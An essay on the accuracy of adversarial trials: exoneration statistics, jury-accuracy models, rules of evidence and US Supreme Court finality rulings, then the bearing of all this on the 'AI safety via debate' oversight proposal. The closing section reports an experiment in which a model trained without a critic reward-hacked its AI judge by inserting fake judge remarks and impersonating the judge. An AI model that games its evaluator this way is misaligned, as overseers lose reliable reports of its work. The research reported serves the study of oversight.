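Ministers and barristers argued over English juries without figures on how often juries get the facts wrong, and until the late 1980s nobody could have supplied any. A prisoner who said he was innocent usually had only more testimony to offer, and a court had to weigh it much as the jury had weighed the original testimony. Judges could therefore be confident in convictions with little risk of being contradicted. In 1923 the American judge Learned Hand called the innocent man convicted "an unreal dream". *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) quotes his remark as an example of that confidence.

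DNA testing gave some of these prisoners better evidence, because it did not depend on whether anyone believed a witness. An Illinois jury convicted Gary Dotson of rape in 1979. Six years later his accuser said she had invented the attack, but the judge believed her original testimony and let the conviction stand. A DNA test then showed that the semen in the case could not have come from Dotson, and in 1989 a court threw out the conviction.

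A DNA test shows only whose cells were left behind. That is usually decisive when a stranger has committed a rape. It doesn't help when a man admits having sex with a woman and claims she consented, and a gunman may leave no cells at all. Davis Vanguard's *DNA Testing Leads to over 600 Exonerations, but Barriers Still Exist* (2026) gives figures from the Innocence Project, an American organisation that represents prisoners seeking such tests. DNA has contributed to more than 600 exonerations since 1989, but fewer than 10 per cent of criminal cases have any DNA evidence. There is no obvious reason to think convictions without DNA evidence are more accurate, since a robbery conviction may rest on the same sort of eyewitness or confession with no DNA to test.

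The Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States* cites a 1995 study of 10,060 cases in which FBI laboratories tested DNA during the investigation. The tests excluded the suspect in more than a quarter of them. These suspects had not been convicted, and the police would have dropped some of them anyway. But before DNA testing, prosecutors had to take such cases to court without knowing which suspects a test would have cleared.

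### What the Registry has recorded

The National Registry of Exonerations, a project of three American universities, also collects cases that did not involve DNA. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a total of 3,646 exonerations from 1989 to the end of 2024. A later count on its *All Graphs* page is 3,754 people, who together lost more than 34,924 years.

The Registry also records what contributed to each wrongful conviction. The table gives the annual report's figures for the 147 exonerations in 2024. Most cases had several causes.

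| Contributing factor | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury or false accusation | 106 | 72% |
| Official misconduct | 104 | 71% |
| Inadequate legal defence | 48 | 33% |
| False or misleading forensic evidence | 42 | 29% |
| Mistaken identification by a witness | 38 | 26% |
| False confession | 22 | 15% |

By 6 April 2026 the Registry had found 97 exonerations for 2025, its lowest figure in an annual report since 2013, though it expects to find more. Bad forensic evidence contributed to 40 per cent of them, and in 32 per cent no crime had taken place, according to extracts in Levy (2026), *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor*. In a no-crime case, for example, a supposed murder might have been an accident or a suicide.

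The most common form of official misconduct was withholding favourable evidence from the defence. It occurred in 95 of the 2024 cases and, according to Levy's *Putting the spotlight on 'Official misconduct'* (2026), in 55 of the 2025 cases. Fuller and Randall expected a defence lawyer to develop the rival account that an investigator overlooks, but a lawyer can't build an account on documents the police have withheld. American prosecutors have had to disclose such evidence since 1963, so officials in these cases broke an existing rule. An inquisitorial judge would face the same problem if the police left the documents out of the file.

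Cross-examination also failed in some of these cases. In 1998 a Minneapolis court convicted Sherman Townsend of burglary because a neighbour said he was certain he had seen Townsend running from the house. Townsend later met the neighbour in prison, and the man admitted that he was the burglar and had named Townsend to confuse the police. Cross-examination, which Wigmore thought was the best way to expose a lying witness, did not expose this one. The Registry lists an inadequate defence among the causes of the wrongful conviction.

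Exoneration totals depend heavily on where people look. Innocence organisations or prosecutors' own review units took part in 93 of the 147 exonerations in 2024. More than 200 other exonerations followed the discovery that one Chicago police sergeant, Ronald Watts, and his colleagues had planted drugs and weapons on people. A country where nobody reinvestigated convictions would record almost no exonerations, so the figures can't be used to compare adversarial with inquisitorial courts. They can't be used to calculate an error rate either. Justice Antonin Scalia divided known exonerations by all felony convictions and got an error rate of 0.027 per cent. Gross and his co-authors call the claim silly, since almost all the known exonerations were for rape or murder, while the convictions covered all felonies, including car theft and tax evasion.

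### An estimate from death row

To measure the error rate, researchers need a group of convictions in which somebody has searched hard for mistakes. Gross and colleagues chose death sentences because prisoners on death row nearly always have lawyers, courts review their cases repeatedly, and everyone involved fears executing an innocent person. American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004. Of these, 117, or 1.6 per cent, were exonerated through proceedings that began in that period.

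That share is an underestimate, because most prisoners leave death row before the search is finished. Courts commonly reduce the sentence to life imprisonment, and the case then loses its lawyers and its urgency. Prisoners who had left death row were exonerated at only about an eighth of the rate of those who remained. The researchers therefore estimated what would have happened if everybody had stayed under threat of execution, using a method from medical research for handling patients who leave a study early.

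To illustrate, suppose courts sentence 1,000 people to death. After five years they exonerate 10 of them, or 1 per cent, and move 490 others off death row. Ten years later they exonerate 10 of the remaining 500, or 2 per cent. The simple rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent. But someone who is never moved off death row has a 99 per cent chance of not being exonerated at the first stage and a 98 per cent chance at the second. Multiplying these gives about 97 per cent, so that person's chance of exoneration is about 3 per cent.

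With the real data, the figure after 21.4 years was 4.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.8 to 5.2. The method assumes that the people who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed, but Gross and colleagues doubt this. They think that executed prisoners were less likely to be innocent, because the search becomes most careful as an execution approaches, and that resentenced prisoners were more likely to be innocent, because judges and governors who doubt a prisoner's guilt often reduce the sentence.

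They checked the effect with a second calculation. By 21.4 years, 2.2 per cent of defendants had been exonerated under threat of execution and 48.3 per cent had been resentenced. If none of the executed prisoners would ever have been exonerated, and the resentenced had twice the average chance, the total would be 4.4 per cent. It would be 4.1 per cent if their chance were 1.77 times the average, and about 3.3 per cent if it were only average.

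An exoneration is an official decision that a person is no longer legally responsible for the crime, which does not prove innocence, and only 18 of 142 death row exonerations came from DNA tests. If a tenth of the exonerated were in fact guilty, the estimate would fall from 4.1 to 3.7 per cent. But the researchers also assumed that every innocent prisoner who stays on death row for 21.4 years is found, which is surely too optimistic and makes the estimate too low. They therefore regard 4.1 per cent as conservative. An estimate close to 4 per cent seems well supported, but calling it a minimum depends on a judgement about resentenced prisoners whose cases hardly anyone has looked at again.

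Risinger made a separate estimate in 2007 using DNA evidence alone. He estimated that tests would have cleared 3.3 per cent of people sentenced to death in the 1980s for murders that included rape, if samples had survived in every case. He had only 11 exonerations to work with, but the two estimates are similar.

Nearly all death sentences follow a jury trial, so these mistakes happened in the fullest adversarial contest American law offers. The rate for other crimes could be lower, because police are more likely to pursue a weak case when someone has died. Gross and colleagues say their result cannot be extended to other convictions.

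### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Exonerations also provide no evidence about wrongful acquittals. Older research covers both kinds of mistake by asking a second person to decide the same case. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in more than 3,500 American criminal trials what verdict they would have given without a jury. In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated part of the study with newer trials from Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. Those judges had to write down their own verdict before they heard the jury's. The table leaves out trials in which the jury could not agree.

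| | Kalven and Zeisel, 1950s | Four cities, 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both for conviction | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Judge and jury both for acquittal | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Judge for conviction, jury acquitted | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Judge for acquittal, jury convicted | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Judges and juries agreed in about 80 per cent of the older trials and 77 per cent of the newer ones. But both convict most defendants, so they would agree 62 per cent of the time even if each ignored the evidence and convicted at its usual rate.

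The statistician Bruce Spencer worked out what such agreement implies about accuracy. In its simplest form, the method of Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, assumes that judge and jury are each right with the same probability, *p*, and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement, *a*, is:

*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

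Solving for *p* and taking the higher of the two answers gives:

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 80 per cent implies that juries are right 89 per cent of the time, and agreement of 77 per cent implies 87 per cent. The formula also has a lower solution, in which juries are wrong about nine times out of ten. That solution fits the agreement rate equally well, so ruling it out requires assuming, on other grounds, that juries are mostly right.

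Spencer treats his figures as upper limits, because judge and jury hear the same witnesses and can be misled together. Suppose that in a tenth of trials false evidence leads both to the same wrong verdict, and in the rest they err independently. The same 80 per cent agreement would then mean that juries are right only about 79 per cent of the time. The Registry's cases suggest that such shared mistakes are common among wrongful convictions. A judge in Townsend's trial would also have heard a confident neighbour and had no way of knowing that the neighbour was the burglar.

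Spencer distinguishes a verdict that is right because it correctly applies the standard of proof to the evidence from one that is right because it matches what really happened, but we can't tell from his formula which of the two it measures. Eisenberg and colleagues found that judges seem to need less evidence than juries to convict, and that the complexity of the evidence explained little of their disagreement. So a judge and a jury may agree that a man is probably guilty but disagree about whether the standard of proof requires more.

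Spencer also fitted a more detailed model to 290 of the newer trials, using what judges and others had said about the strength of the evidence. He estimated that a jury had a 25 per cent chance of convicting a defendant who was not guilty and a 14 per cent chance of acquitting a guilty one. Wrongful acquittals would still outnumber wrongful convictions, as Blackstone wanted, because most defendants are guilty. Of every 100 defendants on trial, about 73 would be guilty, and juries would wrongly convict 7 people and wrongly acquit 10. Roughly one conviction in ten would be mistaken. The sample was small and the four courts were not chosen to be typical, so Spencer warns against applying the results elsewhere. The judges in these studies also knew that nobody would go to prison because of their answers.

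### Which cases reach trial

Even a perfect measurement of jury verdicts would cover only a small and unusual group of cases. About 95 per cent of American felony convictions come from plea bargains, which courts accept in routine hearings without evidence. Most civil claims settle, and the economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in 1984 why those that don't are not typical.

Let *J* be the amount a claimant would win. The claimant thinks the chance of winning is *P*_c, while the defendant puts the claimant's chance at *P*_d. Going to trial costs them *C*_c and *C*_d. The claimant will accept any offer above *P*_c × *J* − *C*_c, and the defendant will pay anything up to *P*_d × *J* + *C*_d. No settlement can satisfy both of them when:

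*P*_c − *P*_d > (*C*_c + *C*_d) / *J*

If a £100,000 claim would cost each side £15,000 to try, it will go to trial only if the claimant's estimate of the chance of winning exceeds the defendant's by more than 30 percentage points. If a bus hit the claimant in front of twenty witnesses, both lawyers will put the claimant's chance near 95 per cent and settle. If the outcome could easily go either way, the claimant's lawyer may put it at 70 per cent and the defendant's at 35, and the case goes to trial. Courts therefore mainly try cases whose outcomes informed people find hard to predict.

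This makes an accuracy of 87 or 89 per cent look better, because an easier mix of cases would presumably produce fewer mistakes. It also makes the share of trials each side wins a poor guide to whether courts are biased. If selection were perfect, claimants would win about half of all trials, whether or not the law favoured them.

Criminal cases follow this pattern only loosely. Juries convicted about 70 per cent of defendants in the newer judge-jury study, not half. Prosecutors drop weak cases, and a defendant facing a very long sentence may go to trial even when acquittal is unlikely. Innocent defendants may go to trial or plead guilty. Townsend refused a plea bargain and lost at trial, but 11 per cent of the Innocence Project's clients in more than 300 cases had pleaded guilty, according to the Davis Vanguard report. In Houston, scores of people admitted possessing drugs before the laboratory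 had tested what they were carrying, and the tests later showed that it was not an illegal drug. Laboratory tests established the truth in these guilty-plea cases too, but no lawyer had contested the facts before a judge or jury. The mistakes count against the American system of justice, but they do not show how partisan argument affects a trial's accuracy.

### Laudan's division of the rules

Interest in wrongful convictions revived Frankel's argument that truth should come first. Its most rigorous advocate was Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, who examined the rules of criminal trials in *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006). He sorted them by what they do to mistakes:

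- *Rules that reduce error* make wrong verdicts of either kind less likely, as when a court excludes an unreliable forensic test.
- *Rules that distribute error* decide which kind of mistake will be more common, as the standard of proof does.
- *Rules that serve other values* protect something besides accuracy, such as privacy or marriage. A rule that stops a wife from testifying against her husband belongs here.

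Laudan argued that a society should decide how much worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal and build that decision into the standard of proof. Every other rule about evidence should aim only at getting the facts right. In practice, he thought, courts favour the defendant a second time by excluding reliable evidence of guilt or telling jurors to ignore a defendant's silence. He argued that this increases the total number of mistakes and leaves nobody knowing the ratio of wrongful convictions to wrongful acquittals. He also questioned the rule that stops prosecutors from appealing against an acquittal, because it leaves wrongful acquittals permanently uncorrected. He wanted courts to admit how much accuracy they give up for other values, though he did not claim that accuracy must always come first.

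Lee (2025), in *The Pursuit of Truth and the Justification in Legal Fact-Finding*, places Laudan in the tradition of the English reformer Jeremy Bentham, who wanted courts to hear nearly all relevant evidence. Bentham ridiculed procedural advantages for the accused as "the foxhunter's reason", comparing them to the head start a huntsman gives a fox. Lee answers both men with Damaška's argument that people who judge evidence have biases and limited attention, so hearing more of it does not reliably bring them closer to the truth. This supports excluding evidence that jurors are likely to misuse, such as a defendant's old convictions, but it does not justify excluding a knife because the police found it unlawfully, which is the sort of rule Laudan found hardest to defend.

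A more direct reply is that some protections that appear only to help the guilty also reduce error. Daniel Seidmann and Alex Stein argued in 2000 that the right to silence helps innocent people be believed. Suppose the police question 100 suspects, of whom 20 are innocent and have true alibis. If silence practically guaranteed conviction, all 80 guilty suspects would invent alibis, and only one alibi in five would be true. If 60 of the guilty could safely say nothing and did so, half of the remaining 40 alibis would be true. The argument works only if many guilty people stay silent, and Frankel had observed that the ignorant ones often talk.

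False confessions are a stronger argument for the right to silence. According to the Innocence Project, DNA had cleared 137 people of murder by July 2020, and 83 of them had been convicted in cases where they or a co-defendant had falsely confessed. A suspect who can end an interrogation is less likely to confess falsely. Laudan could accept this and move the right into his first group. But the example shows that a rule cannot be classified just by reading it, because the classification depends on how police and suspects behave, and there is often very little evidence about that.

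In 2008 Laudan and the evidence scholar Ronald Allen argued that people who worry about wrongful convictions neglect the victims of guilty defendants whom courts acquit and who then commit more crimes. Other defenders of the protections, like Freedman before them, reject this accounting. They usually reply that the state itself inflicts the harm when it imprisons an innocent man, but only fails to prevent the harm when an acquitted robber robs again. Someone who thinks this distinction matters can admit every harm Laudan lists and still think the protections worth having, but can't claim that the protections make trials better at finding the truth.

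Keith Findley, a law professor who has represented wrongly convicted prisoners in Wisconsin, focused less on the rules of evidence than on who investigates. In *Adversarial Inquisitions* (2011) he argued that the innocence cases count against both traditional models. The American model relies on both sides to look for evidence, but usually only the police have the staff and laboratories to do it. Inquisitorial officials are prone to reaching conclusions early, as Fuller and Randall described. Findley proposed borrowing the neutral, publicly funded search for facts from inquisitorial procedure while keeping partisan lawyers to challenge its results. This addresses the most common fault in the Registry's recent cases, which is that evidence never reached the defence. His proposal resembles the plan behind Italy's 1988 code, and Italy's experience suggests that its success would depend on the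 officials who carried it out.

### Finality in the U.S. Supreme Court

A prisoner who finds new evidence has to persuade a court to look at it. American prisoners who have lost their appeals can apply for *habeas corpus*, a procedure in which a court, often a federal one, examines whether their imprisonment is lawful. In *Tehan*, the Supreme Court had implied that protecting the innocent was a good reason to reopen old judgments, but since 1993 it has repeatedly refused to let prisoners reopen a case on a claim of innocence alone.

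Leonel Herrera was sentenced to death in Texas for killing a police officer in 1981. The officer had identified him before dying, and Herrera had pleaded guilty to killing another officer the same night. Ten years after his conviction, he produced sworn statements that his brother Raúl, who had since died, was the killer. Texas allowed only 30 days after a conviction to request a new trial based on new evidence. In *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that new evidence of innocence does not entitle a prisoner to federal habeas corpus unless the original proceedings also violated the Constitution. The majority assumed, without deciding, that executing someone who made a truly persuasive showing of innocence would be unconstitutional, but said the threshold would be extraordinarily high and Herrera fell far short of it.

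Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that a second trial, relying on old evidence, would be no more reliable than the first, and that retrying such cases would burden the states. He added that a governor could pardon a prisoner who was innocent. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, wrote that executing a person who can prove his innocence "comes perilously close to simple murder". Blackmun would have granted relief to a prisoner who showed that he was probably innocent. Texas executed Herrera four months after the ruling.

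Rehnquist's point about old evidence was strong against late statements blaming a dead man, but it is much weaker against DNA, which a laboratory can sometimes read better twenty years later than at the time of the trial. States may also be more generous than the federal courts in reopening convictions. Texas juries twice convicted Kerry Max Cook of murder, and in 1999 he pleaded guilty in return for his release. Two months later, DNA from the victim's underwear turned out to be her former lover's. In June 2024, the highest criminal court in Texas overturned Cook's conviction because he was innocent.

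Congress made federal review harder with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. *Shinn v. Martinez Ramirez* (2022) concerned that law and two Arizona prisoners. Barry Jones was on death row for the murder of his girlfriend's four-year-old daughter. The prosecution's case depended on the girl having been fatally injured during one afternoon in his care. His trial lawyer did not properly investigate the medical evidence, and the lawyer for his later state-court challenge did not raise that failure. A federal judge heard experts who thought the injury was probably older, and ordered the state to retry Jones or release him. The other prisoner, David Ramirez, argued that his lawyer had failed to present evidence of intellectual disability at his sentencing.

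The Supreme Court ruled against both men by six votes to three. It held that the second lawyer's failure counted as the prisoner's own, so the federal judge should not have considered evidence that the state courts had never seen. Justice Thomas wrote that such federal hearings intrude on the states' power to enforce their criminal law, and that endless litigation weakens punishment and deterrence. Justice Sotomayor called the decision "perverse" in her dissent. To prove that his lawyer failed to investigate, a prisoner normally has to produce the evidence that the lawyer missed, and the ruling forbids federal courts to consider it. In 2023, under an agreement with the state, Jones pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, based on his failure to get the girl medical help, and left prison after almost 29 years.

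*Jones v. Hendrix* (2023) concerned a different man, Marcus Jones, and a mistake about the law. In 2000 a federal jury convicted him of possessing a gun despite an earlier felony conviction. He said he had believed his record was wiped clean, but courts then considered that belief irrelevant. In 2019 the Supreme Court decided that the government must prove that such a defendant knew of his status as a felon. Jones had already used the one challenge that federal prisoners normally get. The 1996 act permits another only for strong new evidence of innocence or a new rule of constitutional law, and the 2019 decision met neither condition because it interpreted a statute.

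Six justices held that Jones had no other route. Justice Thomas wrote that a prisoner with such a claim "cannot bring it at all", because Congress had chosen finality over correcting the error. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan objected that a person could now remain in prison for conduct that was never a crime, merely because he had gone to court too early. Justice Jackson dissented separately. The argument about stale evidence has less force here than in *Herrera*, since no jury had decided what Jones knew. The majority relied instead on Congress's authority to decide when litigation ends.

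The prisoner won in *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025). Justin Sneed, a motel handyman, beat the motel's owner to death in 1997. He escaped the death penalty by testifying that the manager, Richard Glossip, had offered him money to do it. No other direct evidence connected Glossip to a plan to kill. Sneed told the jury that he had never seen a psychiatrist, but years later the state handed over a prosecutor's notes suggesting that she knew a psychiatrist had treated him. Oklahoma's attorney general then asked the courts to set the conviction aside. The state's highest criminal court refused, saying that Glossip could have raised the issue earlier and that the new material did not show a violation anyway.

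Five justices ordered a new trial because the prosecutor had let false testimony stand and it could have affected the verdict. Justice Barrett agreed with part of their reasoning but would have sent the case back to the state court. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito in dissent, argued that the state court had relied on its own procedural rules, which the Supreme Court had no power to override, and that the notes did not prove Sneed had lied. Glossip won because the prosecutor had broken a rule of fair procedure, so the majority did not have to decide whether he was innocent. Herrera could not point to a violation of that kind. The Death Penalty Information Center lists official misconduct as the leading cause of wrongful death sentences, and it included the ruling among that year's decisions on the problem. In June 2025 the attorney general announced that Oklahoma would try Glossip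 a third time, without seeking the death penalty.

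## Trials as evidence for AI debate, 2018 to 2026

Courts seldom learn whether a verdict was correct. AI developers face a similar problem when a system answers questions that its human supervisors can't. Developers commonly train systems by having people rate their answers, so a system can earn a high rating for a wrong answer if nobody notices the mistake. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested adding an opponent that is rewarded for pointing out such mistakes.

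"AI safety via debate" (2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and developers train both systems to win as often as possible. If the question is where to go on holiday, one might answer Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to know about the passport or the express service beforehand. But the game rewards honesty only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the paper says only experiments can show when that is true.

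### A theory that does not depend on courts

The theoretical case for debate comes from computer science. Suppose a judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check many. One debater, Alice, claims that there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many are below 512 and how many are from 512 to 1,023. Her two figures must add up to 173, so at least one is false, and her opponent, Bob, points to a false one. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and Bob again points to a false part. After ten rounds they are arguing about one number, which the judge checks.

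Doubling the range adds only one round, so the judge can settle a question about far more numbers than anyone could search. In general, a judge who checks a single proposed answer can handle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If the judge instead watches a debate of many rounds between perfect players, the judge can handle the problems in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. It includes perfect play in board games with a limited number of moves.

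This argument assumes that Bob always finds the false half and that the judge never gets the last small question wrong. It doesn't rely on courts, and the history of trials can't show whether AI systems and their judges will meet those conditions.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied what happens when the judge has limited patience. In their simplest model, the answer depends on several separate facts, each debater reveals one fact per turn, and the judge draws the correct conclusion from whatever she has seen. If the answer depends on five facts and each debater has five turns, an honest debater can reveal all five, which ensures that the judge reaches the right answer. With only four turns each, the right answer is no longer guaranteed. Like Milgrom and Roberts's model of litigation, this one assumes that the parties know everything and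 can't get away with a lie.

### Borrowing from the law

Irving and his co-authors called existing debates between people a useful analogy for AI debate. They singled out legal argument because experts in court explain technical details to judges and jurors who know nothing about the field. They wrote that a better understanding of when legal argument reaches the truth, and when it fails, would help people design AI debates, but they did not claim that trials are accurate.

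They also pointed out that a lawyer has to represent the client's side, whereas an AI debater chooses its own answer, and both debaters may choose the same one. Frankel's complaint that one side in a contested trial has to argue for something false therefore doesn't apply if both debaters can pick the right answer. However, a system that developers reward for winning will still pick a false answer if that makes it easier to persuade the judge.

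A debater can also answer "I don't know", and Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward this answer when the debater can show that the question is too hard to settle. Hart and McNaughton pointed out that a court cannot give that answer.

Other supporters of AI debate have looked to the law of evidence. Lawyers have long argued high-stakes cases before fallible people, so the kinds of evidence that courts exclude may well be the kinds that mislead. For example, American courts generally don't let a prosecutor use a defendant's bad character to suggest that he acted badly again. Developers could train debaters to avoid such arguments, or have a mediator remove the arguments before the judge sees them.

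One sceptic asked why anyone should believe that these rules had evolved to help courts find the truth. The rules may have come to serve the legal system's purposes better, but truth is only one of those purposes, and the people who changed the rules may have been wrong about what misleads a jury. The reply was that truth is the declared goal of the American evidence code, that the code admits almost anything relevant, and that the legal system mostly pursues its other aims elsewhere, such as finality through time limits on lawsuits. Privileges such as lawyer-client privilege are an exception, and courts read them narrowly.

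The sceptic has the stronger argument. Many of the rules that keep evidence from juries developed while lawyers were taking over the English trial, when nobody could compare the accuracy of verdicts with and without a given rule. A rule's declared goal can't substitute for that comparison. But the rules may be worth trying in AI debate, because a developer can run the same thousand debates with and without a given rule and count the errors.

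Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared AI debate with litigation in more detail in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They listed familiar complaints about adversarial trials, several from Frankel and Findley, and noted that some would be easy to fix with machines. The same AI model can argue both sides, so neither side has the better advocate, and a long debate between machines costs far less than a long trial. But when both debaters are the same model, they may overlook the same mistake.

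Critics of adversarial trials, such as Langbein, can recommend a neutral official who looks for the truth, as a German judge does. An AI developer could copy that arrangement only with a system that already seeks the truth, and nobody would need AI debate if developers knew how to build one. Debate might therefore be the best available way to supervise AI, even if an adversarial procedure is worse at finding the truth than a conscientious judge.

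### Why survival and error are both weak evidence

The simplest case for AI debate based on trials would be that partisan argument must be good at finding the truth, because common-law countries have relied on it for about two centuries and people trust the verdicts.

The long survival of adversarial trials is weak evidence that they find the truth, because before DNA testing people seldom had a reliable way to discover that a verdict was wrong. They could see that trials were slow, that a judge took bribes or that the losing side refused to obey, so those are the failures that would have led them to replace a procedure. Adversarial trials may have lasted because they end disputes, or because people like having their own lawyer, as Thibaut and Walker's participants did.

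Public trust in trials is no better as evidence for AI debate. In one of Sevier's experiments, Americans thought adversarial and inquisitorial courts equally legitimate, although they expected less truth from the adversarial courts. Trust based on fair treatment also matters little for AI debate, because nobody needs the losing system to accept the result.

Critics who cite trial errors as evidence against AI debate have a similar difficulty, because many of those errors have nothing to do with argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 guilty people stand trial and juries acquit 100 of them. In 60 cases, the jurors thought the defendant was probably guilty but weren't sure enough to convict. In another 25, the judge excluded decisive evidence because the police had obtained it unlawfully. In the remaining 15, the defence lawyer persuaded the jurors of something false.

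Only the 15 cases in which argument misled the jury bear directly on AI debate. The jurors in the 60 cases judged the facts correctly and would have given the right answer if asked only which answer was more likely. The jurors in the 25 cases never saw the evidence because the court excluded it to discipline the police, and an AI developer has no such reason to hide evidence. Argument therefore misled the jury in 1.5 per cent of all the trials, although 10 per cent went wrong.

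The correct verdicts also need sorting by whether they depended on argument. If a camera had recorded 700 of the 900 people whom the juries rightly convicted committing their crimes, almost any procedure would have convicted those 700. Argument would then have led the jury to the correct verdict in the other 200 cases and misled it in 15, an error rate of about 7 per cent. The same thousand trials can make partisan argument look quite unreliable or almost perfect, depending on which cases people count.

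Real verdicts would be harder to sort. Suppose the evidence against a guilty man, fairly presented, makes his guilt 95 per cent likely, but a misleading cross-examination lowers the jury's estimate to 88 per cent. A jury that requires 91 per cent will acquit him. It would have convicted him if the lawyer had been honest, or if the standard of proof had been below 88 per cent, so the acquittal belongs in both groups.

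Studies of actual verdicts fall far short of this kind of sorting. Spencer's method estimates how often juries are wrong, but not why. The National Registry of Exonerations lists causes, but only for wrongful convictions. Many of those involved withheld evidence, so we can learn little from them about what happens when two debaters have the same information.

### Debates with known answers

Researchers can test AI debate more directly by choosing questions with known answers. Michael and colleagues used difficult comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Two people who had read the story each defended an answer, one right and one wrong. The judge had not read the story and saw only their arguments and short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. Twelve of the nineteen participants came from New York University's debating team.

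For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges did better with two human debaters, by a barely statistically significant margin. They needed to see only 3.5 per cent of the story on average.

When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate had no advantage over a single adviser. GPT-4 repeated itself, quoted few useful passages and was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it advised them to choose the wrong answer, but only 74 per cent of the time when it advised the right one. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that adding a second advocate helps little when both argue badly.

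Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views about it, and half were sceptical of those views. The judges assessed factual claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, for example about how well homemade masks work. Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) tested 507 people in five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person judged only one debate or heard only one adviser.

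The table shows how often human judges chose the correct answer in these studies.

| Subject | Who argued | After a debate | After one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories, 2023 | People | 84% | 74% |
| Science-fiction stories, 2023 | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | GPT-4o | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% | 48.8% |

Debate helped people in three of the four comparisons, but not always by much. In the COVID-19 study, its advantage over a single adviser was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views but only 4.7 points for sceptics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 study, the people who read a debate had been right only 41.3 per cent of the time beforehand, which is worse than guessing, so some of their improvement may be a drift back towards 50 per cent. Their final score of 57.6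 per cent would be a poor basis for supervising anything important.

The comparison with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it would against a neutral expert. The adviser is assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer, which doesn't happen to a French investigating judge. In the COVID-19 study, when judges had started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3 per cent of them kept their answer. Much of debate's advantage may come from avoiding this damage. Like the North Carolina experiments, these studies have no real inquisitor, so they don't compare advocates with a neutral investigator. They do show that two advocates can be better than one, which gives some support to Fuller and Randall.

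The single adviser is a reasonable stand-in for a different danger, an AI system that has learned to please its supervisors instead of telling them the truth. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. Relying on a single AI system without an opponent could be riskier if future systems are more persuasive.

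Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made a fairer comparison. An AI judge saw a problem and a stronger model's proposed answer, with or without a critic's response. Nobody had told the stronger model to defend a falsehood, and the critic acted more as a checker than as an advocate. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A similar limit applies in court, where an opposing lawyer who understands the evidence no better than the jury won't expose many of its weaknesses.

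Developers will probably want AI judges as well as human ones, because training requires far more decisions than people have time to make. Results with AI judges are mixed. In the 2026 study, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that could be chance, and that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A judge that already answers most questions correctly has little room to improve and may change a correct answer to a wrong one after reading a debate.

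Skilful presentation can also move human judges whichever side is right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports the test most like a criminal trial. In it, 369 people judged debates about detective stories, and a manipulative style of argument shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, even though the other side could reply.

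### Training debaters to win

AI debate doesn't answer Frankel's question of how the adversarial method would work if both sides sought the truth, because developers reward AI debaters for winning, much as clients reward lawyers. But developers can observe how that reward affects the debaters, which is very hard to do with lawyers. This effect now matters in practice. Carro and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal by Buhl and colleagues for a debate-based safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe. Such an argument depends on what AI debaters learn from being trained to win.

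Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems. The model solved each problem as Alice, then criticised Alice's solution as Bob. A weaker model, which was not trained during the experiment, acted as judge. It read the solution and the criticism and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers didn't use the correct answers in this training, but they knew them and could use them to check whether the judge was being fooled.

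They also trained Alice without a critic. Her rewards kept rising while her answers got worse, because she was learning to fool the judge. For example, she inserted fake remarks from the judge into her solutions. By 30 per cent of the way through training, she was impersonating the judge or Bob in about 90 per cent of cases.

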